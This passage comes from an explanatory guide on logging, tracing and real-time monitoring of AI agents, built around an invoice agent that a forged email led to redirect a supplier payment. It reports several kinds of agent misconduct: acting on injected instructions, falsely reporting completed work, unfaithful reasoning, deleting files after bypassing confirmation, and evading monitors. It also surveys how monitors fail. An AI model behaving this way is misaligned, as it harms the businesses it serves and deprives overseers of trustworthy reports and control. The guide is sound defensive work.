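The timing of entries matters too. The design in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) writes one entry before each action and another after it succeeds or fails. If the scaffolding crashes while scheduling a payment, the second entry will be missing, and a clerk will know to ask the bank whether the payment went through. If the software wrote entries only after an action succeeded, the log would have no record of the attempt.

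### How a trace links steps

Tracing software usually builds a trace from spans. A span records one operation, such as a call to the model or a tool, with its start and end times. It also records its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. All the spans in a run share a trace identifier, so the software can put them together even if several tools ran at once and their entries arrived out of order.

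If the invoice agent hands a payment to a second agent, it has to pass on the trace identifier. Otherwise the second agent's work will look like an unrelated run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records coherent.

A parent link shows which operation started another, but not where a value came from. To trace the fraudulent account number, the wholesaler also needs a link from the database change back to the email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such provenance links as the most resource-intensive part of a log to record and search at scale. Account numbers are an easy case because the agent copies them exactly, so the scaffolding can search the run's earlier entries for the same digits. This wouldn't work for a total the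 model calculated or a sentence it reworded. Even for an account number, a match shows only where the number appeared earlier, not why the model used it.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is developing common names for these entries. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the record of a model call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents. According to the database company Greptime (2026), releases added tool call details, then the Model Context Protocol, then document retrieval.

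The field names in OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are not yet stable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development", and the repository had no official release. One earlier release replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss newer records. Deployers can still use the conventions to make switching between logging products easier, but they should store the conventions' version number with each trace. They should also check that their software fills in the fields, since a correctly named entry with no arguments or result is of little use.

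### The faulty run as a trace

A short trace of the run that redirected the packaging supplier's payment might look like this. The "Linked to" column combines parent and provenance links.

| Entry | Time | Linked to | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:13:41 | – | Run starts | New email triggers invoice agent, prompt version 12 |
| 2 | 10:13:44 | 1 | Mail tool reads email | Sender not on file; invoice for £6,200; asks for update to account ending 7719 |
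| 3 | 10:13:52 | 1 | Order database returns order | 400 cartons at £15.50 |
| 4 | 10:13:58 | 1 | Supplier database returns record | Account ending 3046 |
| **5** | **10:14:03** | **1, 2** | **Supplier database changes record** | **Account ending 3046 replaced with account ending 7719; number first appears in entry 2; no approval** |
| 6 | 10:14:09 | 1, 5 | Payment system accepts payment | £6,200 on Friday to account ending 7719 |
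| 7 | 10:14:15 | 1 | Agent reports | "Matched invoice to order. Scheduled payment of £6,200 for Friday." |

A log of final answers would contain only entry 7 and miss entry 5, where the agent went wrong. A log of tool names without arguments would be little better, because this change and a legitimate phone number correction would both appear as "update supplier". The old account number is also essential for detecting the change and reversing it.

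With this trace, the clerk could have seen the changed account during the supplier's first phone call instead of two days later. An automated monitor might have caught the change within seconds, but it too would have needed the details in entry 5.

### Deployer logs and tool-provider logs

Chan and colleagues propose that both deployers and tool providers keep activity logs. A deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's log can reveal more about the tool's own effects. The wholesaler's log connects the email to the changed account, and the bank's might show that three other companies have recently started paying the same account.

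Two logs are also harder to falsify than one. If the bank recorded a payment that is missing from the wholesaler's log, somebody has to explain the difference. Both organisations should store a shared reference, such as the run identifier, so that the logs are easy to compare.

Chan and colleagues suggest combining logs from several agents, which could show how a malfunction spreads from one to another. They also want logs to cover changes in the agent itself, including how it manages its memory. If the invoice agent noted that the packaging supplier had changed banks, the log should show which run wrote the note and every later run that read it.

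### Agent identifiers

A bank may not know that a payment order came from an AI agent. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which show other parties that an AI agent is involved and sometimes which one. In a request to a tool, the identifier could be a short header that the receiving software reads automatically. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that one was involved. Identifying the particular agent makes it easier to investigate an incident and hold someone accountable.

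The identifier could link to an agent card. Chan and colleagues suggest including the underlying system's test results and past incidents, the agent's goal, tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for the agent. The bank could use the card to find the deployer, or refuse payment orders from agents that don't meet its security requirements. If the card for the wholesaler's agent had listed permission to change bank details, someone might also have asked why the agent needed it.

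Identifiers only help if agents use them. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can avoid a tool's dedicated interface and use its website as a person would. An attacker could also copy a unique identifier, so it may need cryptographic proof of where the agent came from. A detailed card exposes information about the user, so they suggest asking for more detail only for riskier activities. They present identifiers as an option for further study and do not call for immediate adoption.

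### What makes a log untrustworthy

A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. Ordinary operating systems offer better protection, including files that let a program add entries but not change existing ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an attacker who controls an agent could erase the evidence from an unprotected log, and that the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by agents. At the wholesaler, the scaffolding should write the log to a separate machine where the agent has no account.

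Hash chaining can reveal changes made to log entries after they are written. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes completely if any of the data changes. Each entry's hash is *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*), where *H* is the hash function and *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, so it depends on that entry and every earlier one. If someone edits entry 5, the hashes recomputed from entry 5 onward no longer match the stored ones.

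An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes from entry 5 onwards, so the wholesaler needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. This might be worthwhile for companies that don't trust one another, but the wholesaler could email the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening.

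Hashes can't show that the log was complete or accurate when it was written. If the scaffolding records the agent's calls but not the tools' replies, a reader will see that the agent asked to schedule a payment but not whether the payment system accepted the request. A log of only the agent's messages would have preserved intact the false claim in *Agents of Chaos* that an email had been deleted.

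Missing version numbers cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the agent processes an invoice on Monday, the wholesaler changes the prompt on Wednesday, and the developer updates the model on Thursday. If a clerk asks a month later why the agent handled the invoice as it did, a technician may rerun the invoice on a system that behaves differently. The log should therefore identify the exact versions of the model and tools, and the wholesaler should keep every prompt it has used.

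### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text can leave out what influenced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. In cases where adding the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

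These models are now old, and answering exam questions differs from an agent's work, so the percentages may not apply to the wholesaler's agent. The experiment still shows that something can change a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. An agent can also act against its stated reasoning, as happened in some of the MAST failures.

At the wholesaler, the model might have written, "The supplier has changed banks, so I will update the record." That sentence would not show whether the agent was following the email or its standing instructions. The log should label such text as the model's output and keep it separate from the tools' replies. If the model's reasoning contradicts the supplier database, the database is better evidence of what happened.

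Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can show an investigator where to look. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording it, including plans that the agent considered and rejected. An investigator would want to know if the model wrote that the sender's address looked unusual but went ahead anyway. But if the model didn't mention the address, the investigator couldn't conclude that the address had no influence.

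### Privacy and the cost of detail

A complete log of the invoice agent would contain suppliers' prices and bank details, along with their staff's names and messages. It would also show what each clerk asked the agent to do and when. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over people's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or deployers could use for surveillance. Agent logs may also count as personal data under laws such as the EU's GDPR.

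They suggest limiting how much detail each person can see and how many records each can open. At the wholesaler, a manager might see monthly totals, while a technician could open traces with the names removed. An investigator could request one supplier's full records after giving a reason.

Removing sensitive data from the log can destroy the evidence. If the software replaces every account number with "[redacted]", entry 5 would show one redacted number replacing another. Keeping the last four digits would usually reveal the change without exposing the whole number. A hash would also allow comparison, but a British account number has only eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities to find the right one. To prevent this, the wholesaler would need to include a secret key in the calculation and store it apart from the log.

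Storage is probably a smaller obstacle for an agent like this one. It handles 500 invoices a day at about six steps each, or about 3,000 steps. If the context averages 40 kilobytes of text, saving all of it at every step takes about 120 megabytes a day, or about 16 gigabytes over six months of working days. Scanned invoices would add more, but the software only needs to store each scan once.

Reading the log is much harder. A person who spent ten seconds on each step would need more than eight hours to read a day's entries. Chan and colleagues note that more detailed logs require more expertise as well as money. They describe options from short summaries or samples to a record of everything the agent does. The wholesaler can store full traces but give clerks a daily list of changed bank details and new accounts that they can read without technical knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus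 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly calls for developers to build displays that let users inspect what an agent did for them.

### How long to keep logs

Some deployers promise to keep almost no logs. Chan and colleagues describe a Google service whose "no-logging" terms allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. If the wholesaler had kept its logs only that long, the entry from Monday at 10:14 would have disappeared on Thursday morning, a day before the payment left the bank and almost four weeks before the supplier phoned.

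Chan and colleagues argue that logs may need to outlast the agent, because its effects can appear later or a user may start another agent with the same memory. In the second case, investigators might have to read both agents' logs together. If a run wrote a note to the agent's memory, the wholesaler should keep the trace of that run for at least as long as the note remains in use.

Detecting harm that builds up over many cases requires a long record but not a detailed one. To find the extra £4 delivery charge, someone needs the charges on each invoice for several months, not the full text of every email. The wholesaler could delete full traces after a year, say, and keep one line per payment for longer. This would limit how much personal information it holds while keeping the figures it needs for comparison.

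### Legal duties and standards

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and assessing people's credit, and certain products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act probably doesn't require logs for the wholesaler's agent, because paying a company's suppliers is not on the Annex III list, but it probably would for an agent that screened job applicants for the same company.

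The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and the deployer monitor how the system works. The EU AI Act sets minimum fields for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use, but it prescribes no general format or list of fields, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains.

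Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Six months would have been enough in the packaging supplier's case, but deployers should keep logs longer when harm could take longer to appear.

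The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises directly to keep data it needs to check their compliance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes took effect in July 2026, so older guides that give August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems are out of date.

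Standards bodies are working on the details the Act leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European one, EN 18229-1, was out for consultation. Neither was finished. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft covers how to identify events worth logging and which of them deployers need for monitoring. A company buying an agent now could use the drafts as a guide, but should be wary of a seller who claims that following them guarantees compliance.

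### What deployed agents offer

The 2025 AI Agent Index reports that 10 of 30 products show users detailed traces. That count is a poor guide to how many agents have usable logs, because a deployer may store much more than it shows its users. A trace shown on screen may also be inadequate for an investigation if it omits the prompt version or disappears after a week.

A company can also own a log without being able to use it. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have rules on how long to keep data but often can't prove that those rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The wholesaler can test this by asking the agent's supplier for the complete trace of an invoice from five months ago. The trace should show where the account number came from, which prompt was in use and what the payment system returned.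 The wholesaler should run this test before a payment goes missing, because the supplier may take a week to find the trace or be able to produce only the final report.

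## Monitoring an agent while it runs

A complete trace helps the wholesaler find out what happened to a missing payment, but stopping the payment requires a monitor. A monitor could have held the packaging supplier's change of account on Monday morning, before the agent scheduled the payment.

Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring from logging, because a monitor can examine an action and then discard the data. They compare it with a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message instantly without keeping anyone's chat history. The difference matters to companies that don't want a provider to store their confidential data. Some cloud providers already promise not to log what such customers send to a language model, but still check it for abuse as it passes through.

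The drawback of monitoring is that a monitor has to decide at once, using only the information available at that moment, whereas an investigator can reread the log after a problem comes to light. Chan and colleagues therefore consider monitoring most suitable for clear violations, such as using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive data or exceeding a usage limit, though they say it can also flag unusual behaviour.

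Even a monitor that stores nothing needs the scaffolding to send it each action. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a check that ordinary software applies, such as "hold the first payment to any new account" or "stop a run after 20 tool calls". Rules are fast and use little compute, and the same input always produces the same result. They can also catch failures that more elaborate monitors miss. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a five-line rule that checks whether a run's last step is empty or only a tool call. Over 30 runs, the rule caught all seven in which the agent had stopped without giving an answer, and it raised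 no false alarms. Monitors that looked for unusual behaviour couldn't detect these seven runs.

However, a rule catches only what its author thought of. Holding payments to new accounts won't stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier twice. Rules that search text for suspicious patterns are especially fragile. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark that scores monitors on how early they detect a misbehaving agent, concludes that widely used rules of this kind give false confidence. At the wholesaler, a rule that looks for the phrase "new bank details" would miss an email that says "please use the account below". A rule that checks the account number in the tool call doesn't depend on the email's wording.

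Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints depend on people predicting failures, so monitoring is needed for the failures they can't predict.

### Detecting unusual behaviour

An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and flags runs that differ. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) built one for systems of several agents. They ran each test application more than 2,000 times without a fault and recorded how long each agent took, how many tools it called and what text the model produced. They then trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct these records. Because the network has learned only from normal runs, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, and a large error triggers an alert.

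The results depended on the kind of failure. In one attack, a malicious web page sent an agent in a loop through a set of links. The detector caught 94% of those runs and wrongly flagged 6% of normal ones. When the researchers poisoned a database that the agents consulted, the detector caught 61% of the affected runs but wrongly flagged 65% of normal ones, which is worse than guessing. An agent can take the same time and call the same tools whether the fact it reads is true or false. A version of the detector that examined only the text did better on the poisoned database, catching 71% and wrongly flagging 28%.

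Dubey's behaviour monitor had similar blind spots. It often caught loops and repeated tool errors but mostly missed cases where a tool returned the wrong document. It also missed slow drift away from a goal, because each step looks much like the one before. The monitor needs evidence from several steps after the first error. On traces from another project, where 61% of failures ended within three steps of the first error, it caught only 4.8% of them. Handling an invoice takes about six steps, so this kind of monitor would have little time to detect a failure.

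Normal behaviour also differs between systems. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and did no better than chance. It worked well after recalibration on the second model. Solomon and colleagues found that a detector may also need retraining when a tool is replaced, although training theirs took little more than an hour on an ordinary processor. The wholesaler would have to recalibrate or retrain its detector whenever it changed the model or a tool. It would also have to check the training runs for errors first, because if the agent were already adding £4 to some delivery charges, the detector would treat the extra charge as normal.

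### A second model that reads the trace

A language model can read a trace and judge whether the agent did its job. Unlike a statistical detector, it might flag an email from a misspelt address. But it reads the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker may be able to mislead both.

Judges can also accept an agent's false account of its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs in which a simulated database showed whether the agent had completed the task. It tested whether five models could detect "false success", where an agent claims to have finished something that the database shows it hasn't. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen false success as riskier than a randomly chosen real success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.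 The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, but hiding everything the agent had written still left the best score at about 0.6. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

A much simpler program scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It counts words and phrases and learns which ones accompany false success, but someone has to label the examples it learns from. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.69 or lower.

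Advani also reports that, when each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of its test runs, but only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its test runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes.

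A judge can still catch failures that other monitors miss. Dubey tested one based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which an agent abruptly abandoned its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool's results were corrupted. Dubey's behaviour monitor caught every corrupted result in the same runs.

### Outcome checks

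An outcome check compares what the agent changed with an independent record of what should have changed. At the wholesaler, ordinary software could compare every account in Friday's payment queue with the list saved before the agent was installed, plus any changes clerks have confirmed by phone. This would catch the £6,200 payment whether the cause was a forged email, a confusing footer or a mistake by the model.

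Dubey tested a similar method. The software recalculates a total from the agent's tool results, compares it with the total the agent reported, and checks whether the agent made every call the task required. On one set of runs, the two checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the behaviour monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in that set, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. On that set, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

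These were simple tasks, each with a total that software could recalculate. The checks also don't verify the tools' results, so they would miss a payment to an account number that an attacker had already put in the supplier database. Dubey acknowledges that no monitor can recognise a wrong but plausible value without an outside reference. For the wholesaler, that reference is the saved list.

Independent checking might also prevent some false reports. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, 45% and 48% of failures were false successes, compared with 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the system. Telecom was the only group of tasks with this feature, so something else about it may explain the difference.

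An outcome check can catch only failures that show up in an independent record. The wholesaler has records of accounts, orders and deliveries, but it has no independent record of whether the agent's reply to a supplier was fair or polite. The check also runs after the agent has acted, so it prevents harm only if it runs before the action becomes final.

### Decoys

A decoy is a resource that no legitimate run has a reason to touch, so any contact with one is suspicious, as *Optional Traps* (2026) explains. Security teams have long used decoy servers and passwords against human intruders. The wholesaler could add a fictitious supplier with no orders, and an unused tool called "export all supplier data". It would then receive an alert if the agent changed that supplier's record or called that tool.

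*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes five such tools and treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, with 100% precision. That figure follows from the design and was not measured. An agent struggling with an impossible task might call a tool named "admin_shell" even if no attacker is involved. The alert would still be useful because the call would be a malfunction, but the wholesaler shouldn't assume an attack.

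*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested three fake tools and five fake credentials alongside a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined system caught 117 of 129 successful attacks. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.8%. The paper also reports that the system caught all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, but elsewhere it gives that model's attack success rate as zero, so the paper's percentages need some caution.

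Most of the alerts came from the approved list. With GPT-4o-mini, the list triggered 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. The fake credentials never triggered in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to open the files that held them. Llama 3.3 sometimes put spaces in a bank account number, so the number no longer matched the list entry exactly, and some attacks got through. The wholesaler's software should remove spaces before it compares numbers.

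The decoys did work on some agents that had been told about them. In tests where the attack warned the agent that a fake tool was a trap, agents still called the fake tools 87 times. However, *Optional Traps* points out that few studies compare a system with decoys to an equally secure one without them. Decoys also would not have helped the packaging supplier, because the agent touched only that supplier's real record.

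### Problems that no single step reveals

Each kind of monitor can examine one step, a whole run or many runs together. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking single steps against rules that must always hold, such as never revealing a secret, and assessing whole runs for overall safety. The effects of small early mistakes may become visible only many steps later.

A monitor that reads the whole history may still interrupt at the wrong time. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed 16 models 1,139 simulated runs, one turn at a time, and asked them to interrupt when necessary. All the runs led to harm. In one run, a warning showed that some files were critical, and the agent later bypassed confirmation and deleted them. The right time to interrupt was after the first warning sign but before the harm became irreversible.

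The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted within this window and correctly identified the risk in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models interrupted before there was any sign of danger in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. Many models also relied on alarming words, which an email asking the wholesaler to update an account does not contain. The performance of smaller models largely collapsed when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones.

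Checking every step also gives a monitor more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it will flag 5.9% of correct six-step runs and 39.5% of correct 50-step runs. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared judging a trace step by step with reading it whole. The step-by-step judges missed 42% of errors, compared with 38% for judges that read the whole trace. One step-by-step judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised at least one alarm on about 82% of error-free traces. These judges couldn't see later steps, so the differences may not be due only to judging each step separately. A monitor working in real time can't see later steps either.

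Some problems are visible only across several runs. If an attacker splits a large false invoice into several small ones, each run looks normal, and only a running total for that supplier reveals the fraud. Chan and colleagues give similar examples involving several agents. Thousands of agents moving money quickly could overload a market, even though one alone may be harmless. Prices that move together might reveal that agents are colluding. To detect such patterns, a monitor has to keep some data between runs, but a weekly total for each supplier is far less intrusive than a full log.

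### Measured performance

The table compares results from the studies above. "False alarms" means the share of normal or successful runs that the monitor wrongly flagged.

| Monitor | What it had to find | Caught | False alarms | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector (Solomon and colleagues) | Seven failure scenarios | 77% | 27% | 0.06 seconds |
| Language-model judge (Solomon and colleagues) | The same scenarios | 81% | 40% | 8.4 seconds |
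| Behaviour monitor (Dubey) | Failures in tasks using tools | 54% | 17% | Under 0.001 seconds per step |
| Recalculated totals and required calls (Dubey, later test) | Failures in tasks using tools | 93% | 0 of 64 runs | No model call |
| Word-based classifier (Advani) | False success | 72% | About 5% | 0.001 seconds |
| Approved list and decoys (Rassul and Rashid) | Successful injections against GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 0 of 485 runs | Under 0.05 seconds per call |

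The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which monitor is best overall. Most of the agents also ran on small or old models. Still, the two methods with no false alarms both compared specific values with a reference, though their task was easier because someone had already decided which values mattered.

The wholesaler can wait 8.4 seconds, since the payment doesn't leave until Friday. Cost may matter more. Dubey notes that having a second model judge every step can cost more than running the agent, and Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as the agent itself. It would be cheaper to send the judge only the runs that a rule or detector has flagged.

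A capable agent may recognise that it is being monitored and avoid triggering alerts, so their absence doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

### Why most alerts can be false

Solomon and colleagues tested their detector on sets of runs in which half contained a failure. In practice, malfunctions may be much rarer. Suppose the wholesaler's agent malfunctions in 10 of 10,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of malfunctions but wrongly flags 1% of correct runs. The monitor would give 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

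The share of alerts that are real is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of runs with a malfunction, *r* is the share of malfunctions caught and *f* is the share of correct runs wrongly flagged. When *b* is small, most alerts are false unless *f* is very small too. At the average rates for Solomon and colleagues' detector, the wholesaler would get about 8 true alerts and 2,700 false ones. At the rates for Advani's classifier, it would get about 7 true alerts and 540 false ones, even though half of the classifier's alerts were real in Advani's test.

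A monitor that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise many in use. If the actual false-alarm rate of Rassul and Rashid's system were at its upper limit of 0.79%, the system would raise about 79 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

A clerk could check about 109 alerts over 20 days, which is five or six a day. But if eleven out of twelve are false, the clerk may start dismissing them without looking, as people do with approval prompts.

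A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 8 true and 5 false alerts remain, so 62% are real. The clerk now has 13 alerts to check instead of 109. However, the two checks together catch 81% of malfunctions instead of 90%, so they miss about one more on average.

This calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's, but they may not be, because the runs that reach the second check are not a random sample. Many false alerts might come from runs in which a supplier really has changed banks, and a judge that flags those runs for the same reason will confirm the alerts. If it keeps half of the false alerts instead of 5%, only 14% of the remaining alerts are real. The two monitors can also miss the same malfunctions. If a confident final report leads both to pass a run, adding the second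 doesn't help.

The evidence on independence is mixed. The scores from Advani's classifier and judge had a correlation of 0.41, and combining them improved performance only from 0.834 for the classifier alone to 0.855. But Dubey's monitor and judge missed quite different failures. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, a language model that reviewed the detector's alerts removed about 60% of the false ones, which is useful but far below the 95% in the example. If it removed 60% of the wholesaler's false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, 17% of the remaining alerts would be real.

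The second check is more likely to make different errors from the first if it uses different information. After an anomaly detector flags a changed account, the wholesaler will learn more from a clerk's call to the supplier than from another model reading the same email.

The wholesaler can also apply the monitor only where malfunctions are more common. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs change a bank account, and these include five of the ten malfunctions. If the original monitor checked only those runs, it would give four or five true alerts and about one false one. It would miss the other five malfunctions, so catching those would require other checks.

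### Which actions to check, and when

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) bases the need for monitoring on three factors: how serious the consequences of a failure could be (stakes), how easily someone can correct it (reversibility), and what the agent's design enables it to do (affordances). Examples of affordances are choosing and combining tools freely and keeping memory between sessions. Because no single control catches everything, the report recommends layers of checks before actions, during execution and across steps.

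The invoice agent has access to financial data and makes payments, so its stakes are high. Its tools are fixed, which limits its affordances, but its memory can carry a mistake from one run to the next. The wholesaler could apply the framework like this:

| Action | Why it matters | When to check | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read emails and orders | Low stakes, nothing to undo | During the run, by counting calls | Stop the run and give the invoice to a clerk |
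| Write a note to memory | Can affect later runs | Before storing it | Block anything except an order number, date and status |
| Email a supplier | Nobody can recall it | Before sending | Block addresses not on file |
| Change a bank account | Redirects every later payment | Before the change | Pause until a clerk has phoned the supplier |
| Schedule a payment | Reversible until Friday | After scheduling | Undo it if the order or amount doesn't match |
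| Release a payment | Hard or impossible to reverse | Before the money leaves | Pause it and refer it to a manager |

The framework counts overwriting data as irreversible. If the wholesaler keeps the old account number, it can easily restore it, but that doesn't bring back money already sent to the new account. How reversible an action is depends on what happens next, so the wholesaler should check the change even though the old number can be restored.

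### Responding to an alert

Blocking works best when a rule is exact and a false alarm does little harm. If the software blocks a reply to an unknown address, a clerk can send it by hand. But if it blocked every payment that an anomaly detector flagged, it would wrongly stop about 133 of the day's 500 invoices, given the 27% false-alarm rate in the table.

Pausing suits actions that are risky but often legitimate. Chan and colleagues suggest holding a significant action until the deployer has verified that the user approves it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. They also suggest letting users ask for a person to review any decision that stops their agent. The wholesaler's payment needs to stay on hold until someone answers. If the pause expired after an hour, a payment held at the weekend could go through before anyone had checked it.

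Undoing errors can be partly automated. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and reran it from there. Rerunning alone fixed 16% of the failed runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right answer, fixed 45%. This raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%, and it broke no correct runs because the checks had not flagged any of them. When a tool was broken, however, trying again produced the same bad result.

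Returning the agent to an earlier step doesn't reverse what it has done elsewhere. The wholesaler would also have to restore the old account number and cancel the scheduled payment. If the forged email is still in the context, the agent may make the same change again, so the wholesaler should rerun such an invoice only after a clerk has dealt with the email.

Referring a case to a person is the slowest response and uses the most valuable time, so the alert should show the same details as a good approval prompt, plus the supplier's phone number from the signed contract. The clerk also needs the authority to keep the payment on hold while the supplier checks.

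## Finding the cause of a failure

A clerk who receives an alert may know that a payment is wrong but not why. When the wholesaler's clerk found that the £6,200 had gone to the wrong account, there were at least three possible explanations. The supplier database might have matched the invoice to the wrong company's record. The email might have contained a hostile instruction. Or someone might have planted a false account number weeks earlier, and the agent, working correctly, then used it. Each explanation needs a different repair, so a wrong guess would leave the real fault in place.

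### What to do after an alert

Once the wholesaler has stopped further harm, it can investigate in six steps:

1. Preserve the trace, the agent's memory and the supplier's record as they stand, along with the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools.
2. Work backwards from the harm to the agent's first wrong action.
3. List the rival causes and write down what the log should contain if each one is true.
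4. Replay the run on a test system, changing one thing at a time.
5. Repair every cause within the wholesaler's control.
6. Retest with the original case, variations on it and ordinary invoices.

The first step is urgent because other organisations may be deleting evidence. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The clerk recognised the malfunction exactly 30 days after it happened, so under that policy the developer would have been about to delete its copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend extending the retention period when an incident needs investigating, and keeping logs longer from the start for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

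In the second step, stopping at the most visible problem often misses the original mistake. The payment did the damage, but the agent correctly sent it to the account on record. The mistake was one entry earlier in the trace, where the agent overwrote that record. Later steps can look worse than the original mistake because they inherit it, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls "downstream contamination."

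### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for the third step. Like aviation accident investigators, they look for a chain of causes behind the final error. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the situation and include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution, and come closest to the harm. The term describes visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

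The table applies the framework to the invoice case.

| Possible cause | Example at the wholesaler | Information needed | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: training | Training rewarded finished tasks more than questions | Training documents and change logs | Model developer |
| System: instructions and scaffolding | "Keep supplier details current", with no exception for bank accounts | Prompt, scaffolding logs and change logs | Wholesaler and software firm |
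| Context: task | Nobody specified what evidence a change of bank requires | The request that started the run | Wholesaler |
| Context: tools | The supplier database returns another company's record | Tool version, errors, and stored data before and after the run | Tool provider and wholesaler |
| Context: information | A forged email | Full text of the email and of every tool's reply | Wholesaler |
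| Observation | The agent overlooks the misspelt sender's address | Model's reasoning, outputs and tool calls | Wholesaler, if its scaffolding stored them; otherwise the model developer |
| Understanding | The agent treats the sender as the real supplier | As above | As above |
| Decision | The agent notes that the address looks odd but makes the change anyway | As above | As above |
| Execution | The agent sets out to correct a phone number but changes the account number | As above, including the exact contents of each call | As above |

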